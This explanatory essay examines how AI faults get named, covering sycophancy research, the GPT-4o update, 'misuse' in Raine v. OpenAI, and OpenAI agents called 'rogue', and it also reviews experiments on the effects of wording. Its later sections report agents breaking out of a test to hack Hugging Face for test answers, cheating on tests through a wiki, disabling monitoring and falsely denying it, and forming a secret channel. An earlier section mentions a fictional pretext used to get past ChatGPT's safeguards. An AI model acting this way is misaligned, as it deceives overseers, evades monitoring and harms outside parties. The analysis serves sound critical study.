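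The White House argued that the new name better captures the "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. That description fits the best current models reasonably well, since they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, but the order also applies the name to spam filters, which fit it poorly. The new name matches its definition less closely than "frontier model" does, because "frontier model" at least excludes small models.

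So far the effect has mostly been confusion. Giella found that the State Department's page on one programme describes it as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, presumably in the older sense, as the order's definition is broad enough to include spam filters. Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve the new term for models that are close to superintelligence or have reached it.

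Sinha argues that words like these "derail legal and policy frameworks". The order has not done so yet, because it left the statutory definition alone. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, likewise describes existing legal definitions as unchanged "for now". But the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. If Congress wrote a narrower definition into existing statutes, systems that those statutes now cover could fall outside them.

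## “Sycophancy”, “misuse” and “over-persistence”: names for what went wrong

AI labs sometimes use harsh words for their products' faults. "Sycophancy", which means flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of the truth, is an insult in ordinary English, yet researchers at Anthropic helped make it a technical term. OpenAI has used milder language. Defending a lawsuit over a teenager's death, it cited his "misuse" of ChatGPT. When its agents weakened the company's own safety monitoring, it suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence. Journalists instead called the agents "rogue", which can mislead in other ways.

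### From a thought experiment to a measurement

In ancient Athens, a sycophant made false accusations for personal gain (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025, *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*). Ajeya Cotra, who worked for a grant-making foundation rather than a lab, applied the word to AI in a 2021 essay about dangerous goals. She compared an AI developer to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The candidates include "Saints", who want to help, "Schemers", who have plans of their own, and "Sycophants", who do whatever pleases the child in the short term. The child cannot reliably tell them apart, because all three can do well in an interview. An AI financial adviser that pursued approval might likewise put its customers into Ponzi schemes because the returns looked excellent.

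Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, made sycophancy measurable in 2022. They gave a model a description of the user, such as a 38-year-old doctoral student in computer science at MIT, and checked whether its answers shifted to suit that person. Larger models repeated the user's preferred answer more often, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026).

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues then tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more realistic tasks.

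| What the user did | What the assistants did |
|---|---|
| Asked for comments on a poem, argument or solution, and said they liked or disliked it | Praised it more if the user liked it, and less if the user did not |
| Replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | Often apologised; Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions |
| Suggested a wrong answer but said they were really not sure | Became less accurate, by up to 27% for Llama 2 |
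| Credited a famous poem to the wrong poet | Often repeated the wrong name, although they could identify the real poet when asked |

They also looked for a cause in the comparisons Anthropic had collected to train its assistants. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses for 23 features, such as whether a response was truthful or matched the user's views, and estimated how much each feature affected which response people preferred. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the most predictive features, though truthfulness helped too. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

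An effect of that size can still matter in training. If agreeing with the user raises a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to 56%, a reward model that has learned this will score it ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24, points higher. Training may then make the assistant agree with users far more than 56% of the time if the responses are otherwise equal. In practice, responses also differ in other ways. When Sharma and colleagues selected responses more strongly for a high score from Claude 2's preference model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

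These researchers worked for Anthropic and described a fault in Anthropic's assistants, which they traced partly to the company's training data. A company that wanted a forgiving name could have called the behaviour "over-agreeableness". "Sycophancy" also leaves a company little room for strategic polysemy, because the everyday sense is at least as unflattering as the technical one.

### The GPT-4o update

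OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable". The developer Simon Willison (2025) called this first explanation "relatively thin", but compared the longer one that followed to a good engineering report on a service failure.

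The longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

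OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no test for it that an update had to pass before release. Sharma and colleagues had published their tests and code 18 months earlier. Having an accurate word and a way to measure the problem did not protect anyone while the results had no effect on the company's release decisions. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to make such results count in those decisions.

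“Sycophancy” may have been too mild a word for this update. OpenAI said that besides flattering people, the model had fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Someone who reads only that a chatbot was sycophantic will probably imagine excessive compliments, which are less dangerous to a person in a crisis than endorsement of a reckless plan.

Critics and officials have since used the word to criticize the industry. In December 2025, dozens of US state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Companies that had measured sycophancy themselves could not easily dismiss the term as an outsider's insult.

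### How precise the word is

Batzner and colleagues found five main ways of measuring sycophancy, but none that involved asking people whether they perceived a response as sycophantic. They recommend calling the behaviour "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" unless researchers have measured human perception. Two researchers switched from "sycophancy" to "agreeableness bias" between two drafts of a paper.

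Their complaint about measurement is fair, but perception is a poor test of whether sycophancy has occurred. Successful flattery often goes unnoticed, and OpenAI's trial users liked the update. For factual questions, a researcher can ask the same question with and without the user's opinion and check both answers against the truth. Advice is harder to test because there is no agreed correct answer to whether someone should leave a job. *From Preference Data to Personalization* addresses this by rating each user's claim for validity, stakes and how open the question is, so that agreeing with a sound claim does not count as a fault.

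"Sycophancy" also covers behaviours that may need different remedies. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured 13 versions of open models at successive stages of training and found two behaviours with different origins. One of them, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from models that had only learned to continue text but present in every model that had received further training. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed kinds of sycophancy in 948 situations. A program given only the responses identified the kind 57.8% of the time, whereas the models' internal activity separated the three perfectly from the 14th layer onwards. A developer who measures one kind could therefore miss another, much as "hallucination" rates can refer to different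 errors. But each of these behaviours still fits the ordinary meaning of "sycophancy" reasonably well.

"Reward hacking" is a similarly frank term. It means earning a high score in a way the developer did not intend, as when an agent that has to make a program pass its tests alters the tests instead. Some researchers call this "specification gaming" and count sycophancy as an example, because human raters mistakenly reward agreement. The word "reward" directs attention to the score, which the developer chose, although "hacking" can suggest a break-in. Developers can often measure the behaviour by checking whether the work was really done, and *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* lists it among the problems they can detect and evaluate.

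### "Misuse" in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the GPT-4o update. He had first used ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it for months. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. In their complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" and allege that ChatGPT validated his plans.

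OpenAI replied in November 2025 that there had been "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", according to LexisNexis' *OpenAI defends ChatGPT in lawsuit over U.S. teen's death*. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that the company pointed to its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. According to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company also says that Raine had been having suicidal thoughts for years, got around ChatGPT's safeguards by pretending to ask about a fictional character, and received more than a hundred suggestions to contact crisis services.

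The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

The courts have not yet decided who is responsible. The Raines filed in San Francisco Superior Court, where 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI were under way by December 1, 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports that the families do not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that many of their claims resemble earlier ones against Meta over social media.

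### When misuse is foreseeable

Defendants often list every version of a defence that might succeed, as OpenAI did with its string of adjectives, but the adjectives mean different things. Whether a use is "unauthorized" depends on rules that OpenAI wrote, just as jaywalking became an offence under rules that the motor industry had promoted, while whether it is "unforeseeable" depends on what a company could have known. The two descriptions also conflict to some extent, because a rule against using ChatGPT for suicide is good evidence that the company foresaw that people might try.

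The number of people who use ChatGPT makes the claim of unforeseeability harder to defend. OpenAI said in April 2025 that 500 million people used it each week. If only one in a thousand of them mentioned suicide, that would be 500,000 people a week. *Litigation Case Study*, from the advocacy group Center for Humane Technology, adds that OpenAI markets ChatGPT for many purposes, so a teenager who moves from homework to personal troubles has not done anything unusual.

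OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update supports both sides. The company said it already tested how its models answered questions about suicide. But it also said that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. OpenAI published the account three weeks after Raine's death and before his parents sued, so the company probably did not write it with their case in mind.

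More detailed evidence could help decide between the two explanations. The company's records might show how often its safeguards failed in long conversations, or when users claimed to be writing fiction, and whether staff knew this before 2025. If such failures were common and known, Raine's use was foreseeable even if it broke the rules. If ChatGPT refused reliably and he had to find an obscure way around its refusals, "misuse" would be more accurate. The full conversations would show whether he or the chatbot first suggested the fictional pretext. Researchers could also test whether distressed users who follow every rule receive similar responses.

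The totals in the case are less informative. According to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in Raine's messages, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. Some of ChatGPT's mentions must have come in advice to seek help, so their total does not measure encouragement. A hundred referrals to crisis services do not show that the other messages were safe, either. The flags matter more because they suggest that the system detected the danger, though they leave open what it did next.

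The idea of misuse can also affect what a company tests. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that the safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on "direct harms performed by a malicious user". This is what "misuse" usually means in AI safety, such as when a criminal asks for help with a cyberattack. Tests designed around such users would tend to miss a teenager in distress, although OpenAI did separately test questions about suicide.

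### Agents that "went rogue"

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. This was reward hacking carried out through an actual cyberattack. OpenAI later disclosed other incidents, which it often described differently from the headlines.

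| Event | OpenAI's words | Words in the press |
|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face break-in | "security incident"; "unprecedented cyber incident" | "went rogue" (BBC); "broke out" (CNBC) |
| Agents' use of a German wiki to cheat on tests | "misalignment" | "rogue behavior" (CTech) |
| Two agents' weakening of safety monitoring | possibly "benign" over-persistence | "disabled their own monitoring" (ABC News) |

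Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* contrasts the BBC's headline with OpenAI's, which announced that OpenAI and Hugging Face had partnered "to address security incident". OpenAI's headline is accurate but omits that its own agents were the intruders. The company was more forthcoming in the statement itself, where it conceded that it needed to improve its models' alignment, its protections during tests and its monitoring, as Scientific American reports. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) covers a fuller report from August, which disclosed that agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems and sometimes tried to hide what they had done.

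"Rogue" conveys that nobody ordered the break-in, but it can also make the company seem like a victim, because a rogue employee is one who betrays an otherwise sound employer. Sinha objects that "rogue agency" and "clandestine coordination" dramatize the agents as humanlike. Writers can avoid both problems by stating what happened: during a test that OpenAI designed, its agents broke into another company's systems, and its safeguards failed to stop them.

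"Over-persistence" is harder to assess. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents that October. One agent switched off alerts to the security team because its interpretation of an earlier instruction about sending messages was too broad. Another, while moving a program, removed a monitoring tool to match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it had not. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards.

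Persistence is normally a virtue, so "over-persistence" sounds like too much of a good thing, and calling it "benign" also excuses the motive. The term fits the removal of the tool, which helped the agent finish its task as it understood it, but it explains the false denial much less well. However, OpenAI offered the term only as a possibility and said it had no "satisfying explanation", which is more candid than confidently choosing a mild or harsh label.

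An experiment could test whether "over-persistence" is the right term. If agents sometimes removed a monitoring tool when it got in the way of a task, but almost never otherwise, that would suggest over-persistence. If they removed it equally often in both situations, they would seem to be avoiding the monitoring itself, and calling the behavior "benign" would be badly wrong. OpenAI says it is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

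### "Civilizations" of agents

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went much further than the headlines in a widely read essay on the Hugging Face break-in, describing the agents as three successive "civilizations" and calling two of them Philip and Alexander, after the Macedonian kings. Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate Over AI* recounts the dispute that followed.

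The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected that such language could "distract attention from the lax sandboxing and evaluation protocols", meaning OpenAI's failure to confine and test the agents properly. He also worried that people would conclude the agents were conscious and deserved legal rights. The economist Christian Catalini wrote that "the model did not want to escape", and blamed a race between labs that rewards speed over security.

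Patel replied that over a thousand agents had set up a secret channel, organised hierarchies and pursued shared goals, and that some had knowingly sacrificed themselves for those goals. The agents called themselves a "collective". Patel saw no value in refusing to speak of intentions when the behaviour was "impossible to make sense of without these concepts".

Patel has a good argument for some of his vocabulary. Someone defending a network against such agents will predict their behaviour better by asking what they are trying to achieve than by thinking about word prediction. This does not require the agents to be conscious. A chess player can say that a computer wants to trade queens without believing that it has feelings. Catalini's flat denial that the model wanted anything therefore does little to help the defender.

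"Civilization", by contrast, suggests a culture and a history, and "sacrifice" suggests that the agents had something to lose. McDermott's renaming test separates these suggestions from the evidence. If Patel had written "group G0034", readers would still have learned that the agents exchanged messages, divided up work and sometimes gave up their own part in it for the group's goal. The agents' use of "collective" adds little evidence, because they learned their words from human writing.

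Seth is right that a story about emperors leaves little room for the engineers who set up the test, but that does not make the agents' conduct a distraction. An investigation has to explain both why the agents attacked another company and why OpenAI failed to contain them, just as investigators of the Audi 5000 had to consider both its pedals and its drivers.

### Whether alarm is advertising

Some critics suspect that OpenAI benefits from dramatic accounts. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, called talk of the models' autonomy "a convenient framing", because it absolves the company while making its products look extremely powerful. In her view, basic engineering practices would have prevented the break-in. The mathematician Ann Dooms, in an article republished by VUB, thought that OpenAI had encouraged the humanlike framing that Patel adopted. The security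 researcher Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*.

OpenAI's wording gives them some support. Its statement said the incident involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", a phrase that would fit equally well in an advertisement. OpenAI could have expressed regret for the break-in without praising the skill involved.

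But the admission was also risky. Hutchins noted that the law on hacking by AI is unclear, since the offence depends on acting knowingly, and OpenAI had publicly connected its product to an attack on another company. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives demanded more details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions. Sinha names the incident as one reason safety took over policy discussions that September. A company that uses frightening disclosures as advertising risks new laws and lost customers.

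The alarming description may also be true. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications of the first publicly known attack that AI agents designed and carried out themselves. Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but the attack happened regardless of who gains from discussing it. Poor safeguards and powerful agents could both be part of the explanation, and poor safeguards are more serious when agents can break into another company.

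OpenAI's other disclosures do not look much like advertising, since an agent that misreads an instruction and then gives a false account of its work is hardly impressive. CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard* says OpenAI acknowledged the use of the German wiki only after Reuters had reported it, so the company evidently did not treat every alarming story as good publicity. OpenAI said the industry lacked clear standards for disclosing such incidents. A standard report could require every lab to state what its agents did, which safeguards failed, who was harmed and what remains unexplained, regardless of whether the headline called the agents over-persistent or rogue.

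## Experiments on wording, and the part played by money

Most complaints about the labs' vocabulary assume that different words would have led people to different judgments. Researchers have tested that assumption with crash reports, crime stories and descriptions of software. They found some effects, mostly small, and another team failed to replicate one well-known effect. Companies can also influence research by deciding whom to hire, what to publish and who may see their data.

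### Who hit whom

No one can now test how the word "jaywalker" affected people in the 1920s, but Tara Goddard and three colleagues tested how similar language affects readers today. Gizmodo reports that they gave each of 999 people one of three accounts of a crash. One account focused on the pedestrian, who wore dark clothing, and another on the driver. The third added context about crashes in general. *Does news coverage of crashes affect perceived blame?* (Nira, 2020) gives examples of the changes, such as replacing "A car jumped the curb" with "A driver drove over the curb". Readers of the driver-focused account blamed the driver more and the pedestrian less.

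Von Schneidemesser and Caviola, in *Language Matters* (2025), repeated the experiment in Germany with 1,537 people.

| Readers' answers | Usual wording | Driver-focused wording | Driver-focused wording with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's share of responsibility | 43.5% | 48.1% | 54.8% |
| Pedestrian's share | 48.9% | 44.4% | 33.2% |
| Share due to other factors | 7.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Would revoke the driver's licence if a court convicted him | 29.8% | 35.8% | 49.0% |
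| Support redesigning the street | 66.9% | 69.9% | 72.6% |
| Support a campaign to teach pedestrians to cross safely | 52.5% | 56.5% | 47.6% |

The new wording raised the driver's share of responsibility by 4.6 percentage points. That is about a fifth of the standard deviation of individual answers (about 24 points), which researchers usually call a small effect. The context produced a bigger shift, but readers also learned that the street had no pedestrian crossing and that drivers there often broke the speed limit, and they no longer read that the driver had "overlooked" the pedestrian. People who change their minds after learning such things are responding to evidence, so only the 4.6 points count as an effect of wording.

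The wording alone did not significantly change support for any of the policies. The context seemed to have slightly more effect, but the groups differed somewhat in their politics. Among people who read the second version, 27.2% supported the far-right AfD, compared with 19.0% of those who read the third. If AfD supporters were 30 percentage points less likely than other people to favour redesigning the street, that difference would account for about 2.5 of the 2.7 points between the two groups.

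The driver-focused version replaced "accident" with "collision", used active verbs and mentioned the driver instead of the car, so the experiment cannot show which change mattered. Some editors have singled out "accident", which the British Medical Journal banned in 2001. But von Schneidemesser and Caviola cite earlier research suggesting that the English word has less effect than such editors assume on whether people think a crash was preventable.

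### Crime as a beast or a virus

*Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) reported a larger effect from a single word. In one experiment, 347 people read a paragraph about the fictional city of Addison that began "Crime is a beast" or "Crime is a virus", and were then asked what the city should do. Those who read "beast" were more likely to propose policing and punishment, while those who read "virus" were more likely to propose social reform. According to the paper, one metaphor could shift opinion by more than the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Few readers noticed the metaphor's influence, and they usually said they had been influenced by the crime figures, which were the same in both versions.

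Three further experiments tested how this worked. In the first, 312 people thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a version without the metaphor. This made no difference, so the word apparently had to describe the crime to have an effect. In another experiment, 185 people could choose one topic to investigate before advising the city, and they tended to choose topics that suited the metaphor. When the metaphor came at the end of the paragraph instead of the beginning, 190 other people showed no such tendency. A name might therefore matter most when people hear it before the facts, but finding an effect in one modest sample and not in another is weak evidence that the position made the difference.

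In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), Thibodeau and Boroditsky found the effect again when people chose from a list of five policies. The researchers counted three of the five as enforcement. One of these was neighbourhood watch programmes with "more community outreach", which others might well call reform.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, tested the 2013 result in four experiments, one Dutch and three American. They added a neutral version, "Crime is a problem", and removed later phrases that could extend either metaphor, such as "defense systems have weakened". In two experiments they measured people's opinions both before and after reading. They found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read.

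The first three of these experiments could easily have missed a small effect. Steen and colleagues calculated that each had about a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but only a 27% or 28% chance of detecting a small one, about the size of the German crash wording's effect. They therefore designed the fourth experiment to have at least 967 participants, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, but again found none.

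Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that public opinion about crime had shifted since their first studies, and that the metaphors still influenced people. They also stressed the need for carefully controlled materials. If the effect depends so much on the materials and the date, it is a poor basis for predicting how the term "distillation attack" affects a security official.

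### "Algorithm", "AI" and human-like descriptions

Names for AI systems affect what people imagine. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, gave each of 397 people one of ten terms and asked what they associated with it. The choice of term explained 44% of the variation in how familiar the thing seemed, 36% in how easily people could picture it, and 18% in how competent they thought it was. For complexity, controllability and resemblance to a human, the figures were 11% to 14%. With ten groups of this size, chance would produce about 2%.

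The term made no significant difference when the same people judged whether the system would do better than a human at 13 tasks, such as reading X-rays or predicting the weather. Langer and colleagues suggest that a direct comparison with humans may have led people to think of every system simply as "not a human".

In a second experiment, 622 people read that a manager, or a system called by one of six names, assigned a factory worker's tasks or evaluated an employee's phone calls. Overall, people trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence". They also thought the algorithm's and the statistical model's decisions were fairer. A longer questionnaire about fair procedures showed no effect of the term. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of the six for evaluating employees and the worst for assigning tasks.

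These results complicate the usual criticism of the term "AI". In the first experiment, people saw "artificial intelligence" as more competent than most alternatives, as critics would expect. Bender and Inie mention a finding like this as a reason to avoid the term. But in the second experiment people trusted it less than "algorithm", so a company that wanted trust might do better with that word. The data are also from before ChatGPT, and people may now associate "AI" with quite different things.

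Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested whole descriptions. They invented 16 products in eight pairs, such as two drones or two shopping assistants, and described each one in both human-like and plain terms. The human-like descriptions portrayed the product as thinking, acting, communicating or having a biological structure such as neurons. Each of 954 people saw one product of a pair described in human-like terms and the other in plain terms, and chose which they would trust more.

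The descriptions made no significant difference overall. When people chose a product for their own use, they picked the one with the human-like description 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51.0%. If the choices were independent, the margin of error would be about 1.4 points, which would rule out a large average effect in this kind of choice. People did prefer human-like descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants. They preferred plain descriptions of drones in the first of two rounds, but not in the second. Inie and colleagues made dozens of these comparisons, so a few would probably look significant by chance.

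The design may also have hidden some effects. In the first round, 258 of 320 people chose the shopping assistant Shoppr over its rival, mostly regardless of the wording. A description can only change the choice of someone who is nearly undecided. Many participants also said they distrusted both products and had picked the less bad one. The experiment therefore measured which product people preferred, and cannot show whether human-like language makes people rely too much on a chatbot they already use.

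### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment seems to compare "hallucination" with "error" or "fabrication" as names for the same false output. The nearest studies vary other things. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists experiments on warnings, explanations and descriptions of a system's accuracy, including one that compared ChatGPT's standard warning that it "can make mistakes" with an alternative. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared three styles of apology from a chatbot that had made an error. Its participants distinguished between the responsibility of the code, the programmer and the company, so asking only whether "the AI" was to blame would miss those distinctions.

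A good experiment would be cheap. Readers would see the same account of a lawyer whose court filing cites a case invented by a chatbot, with only the word for the chatbot's output differing between groups. They would then divide responsibility among the lawyer, the system and the company that made it. Researchers would need about 400 readers for each word, or 1,200 for three words, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as that of the German crash wording.

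Even a clear survey result would leave the larger claims about "hallucination" untested. Survey participants read a paragraph or two about an invented situation and answer at once. A researcher choosing a topic knows the word's technical meaning, has months to think, and has a supervisor and a grant to consider. Legislators hear rival terms from lobbyists and opponents, and vote on a text that may define its own words. Researchers and legislators may therefore be much harder to influence than survey participants.

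Legislators and scientists could also be more affected, because they may meet a term every day for years, and because some of them write the definitions that everyone else has to use. Brookings argues that human-like terms affect how policymakers describe AI systems, and that these descriptions can influence legal duties even if the terms never enter the law. This is plausible, but Brookings supports it with a catalogue of terms rather than a test. To test it, researchers would have to study legislators' drafts or scientists' proposals, which are harder to obtain than survey answers.

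### What money can do without words

Suppose a university researcher wants to know whether months of chatbot use make people worse at writing. She needs records of what many people typed over those months, and the company that runs the chatbot has them. If she takes a job there, she may get the data and enough computing power to use them, but her employer will have a say in what she studies and whether she can publish it. This is true whether she calls the problem "deskilling", "over-reliance" or something else.

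*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares what companies and universities publish, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each paper had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, it counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

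The researchers used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 papers about safety or reliability from their titles and abstracts, then used a language model to sort them into eight categories. Corporate work was concentrated in alignment and testing models before release. Research on ethics and bias was much more prominent at the universities.

With shared papers divided this way, the companies produced 30% of the generative AI papers from eleven leading institutions but received 60% of the citations. The true imbalance is probably larger, because the data omit the InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations. Companies' share of all AI research could be quite different.

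Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for keywords about risky uses and behaviour. Dividing their counts by each group's total output gives the following rates.

| Topic | Papers per 1,000 from universities | Papers per 1,000 from companies |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy, addiction and reward hacking | 4 | 4 |
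| Advertising and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" such risks, which take up only 4% of company papers. But they take up only 6% of university papers, and the share of papers on accuracy is about twice as large for companies as for universities. A company's wish to protect its products cannot directly explain why universities neglect the same subjects. Lack of data might explain it, since outsiders cannot see user logs or internal incident reports, though that would still be an effect of corporate control.

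The counts have other weaknesses. The keywords for medicine were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search would miss an abstract that mentioned only patients and diagnoses. The counts therefore partly reflect vocabulary, as does Roytburg and Miller's comparison of safety and ethics research. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, in which labs report some of their work on sycophancy and reward hacking, and they could count only what companies chose to publish. Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite a report that the company may be holding back research for competitive reasons.

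They attribute the pattern to commercial incentives and to a philosophy that prioritizes unlikely but catastrophic risks, but they tested neither explanation. If the philosophy is responsible, researchers may have chosen their topics out of conviction, and neither their salaries nor vocabulary would be the main cause.

### How to separate the two causes

To isolate the effect of a word, researchers need a case where the term changed but the funding did not. Suppose a foundation renames its "AI safety" programme "AI security" but keeps the same budget, rules and staff. Proposals about bias then fall from 20% of the total to 8%, while at a similar foundation that kept the old name they fall from 20% to 17%. The new name would account for about nine percentage points of the 12-point drop. To measure the effect of money, researchers would look for a programme that kept its name while its budget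 or sponsor changed.

The effect of wording is harder to isolate outside experiments. When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, the government also announced a narrower focus, so any change in its research could be due to either the new name or the new focus. The bans on "light" cigarettes are closer to an experiment, because manufacturers went on selling the same cigarettes under other names. One study found no change in how much people smoked after a ban, but many smokers took the new colour names to mean the same thing as "light".

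President Trump's order on "Super Intelligence" may prove more useful. It changed the term in federal documents but not the legal definition, while California told its agencies to keep "artificial intelligence". In a few years, researchers could compare the proposals sent to federal and Californian programmes whose budgets stayed about the same. Applicants might still read the new name as a hint about what the president wants to fund, and would then be responding to expected money rather than to the word.

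MSG research allows a rough comparison of funding with the wording nearly constant, because scientists with and without industry funding studied the same condition under much the same names. The two groups broadly agreed about large doses. This suggests that money did not determine their main conclusion, although it may have affected which trials took place.

No example from the AI labs cleanly separates the effect of wording from the effect of money. "Alignment", for instance, became popular while funding for the work was growing. The two causes also reinforce each other. Cephalon paid an agency to write talking points about pseudoaddiction, and an AI lab whose papers attract many citations spreads its terms along with its results. On present evidence, control over data and jobs looks like the stronger influence on what researchers study. It can stop a project, whereas the effects measured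 for wording are small and come from studies of people who are not researchers.

### Replacement phrases and definitions

Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, suggest replacements for many human-like terms.

| Usual phrase | Suggested replacement | Likely advantage or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| "ChatGPT assisted students" | "the students used ChatGPT" | Makes clear who acted, in about as many words |
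| "chatbots are good at" | "chatbots are good for" | Draws attention to the purpose, but says less about how well they perform |
| "artificial intelligence" | "probabilistic automation" | More specific, but does not fit every product sold as AI |
| "hallucination" | "undesirable output" | Loses the information that the output is false |
| "AI agent" | "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" | Adds a criticism that may not be true of a particular agent |

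The first replacement has the best support, because it resembles the change from "car" to "driver" in the crash reports. "Undesirable output" is less useful because it also covers correct instructions for making a bomb. Bender and Inie are openly campaigning with their phrase for "AI agent", since they like that its initials spell an unpleasant word. Someone who objects to loaded terms from companies should be wary of this one too.

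Bender and Inie do not report a test of these phrases. The closest evidence is the 2024 experiment they ran with two colleagues, in which plain descriptions did not reduce trust overall. Their January 2026 article nevertheless states that human-like language "promotes misplaced trust". Such language may do so in long conversations, which the experiment did not cover. Accuracy is a better argument for the replacements, because a writer has a good reason to avoid a misleading description even if most readers would not be misled.

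Another proposal is that papers should define each disputed term and say how they measured it. Kim and colleagues' audit of hallucination research shows the need for this, but it doesn't show that a rule would work, because most of the authors they surveyed already endorsed a distinction they had not applied. Langer and colleagues repeated an earlier study in which people had trusted an algorithm about as much as a human manager to assign work. They got the same result with "robot" and "computer program", but with the other four terms people trusted the system significantly less than the manager. Each group had only about 44 people, so some of this may be chance. Still, a paper that reports people's trust in "AI" should give the exact words its participants read.

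Definitions take little effort and let readers compare results, but they do not give anyone access to data. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies running high-risk systems share records of how the systems behave, while protecting users' privacy. Approved academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies and researchers would have some protection from lawsuits, much as American banks do when they report suspicious transactions. Nobody has tried this on a large scale with AI, and companies might record less if they had to share their records. But the arrangement would let the researcher in the earlier example study months of chatbot use without working for the chatbot's maker.
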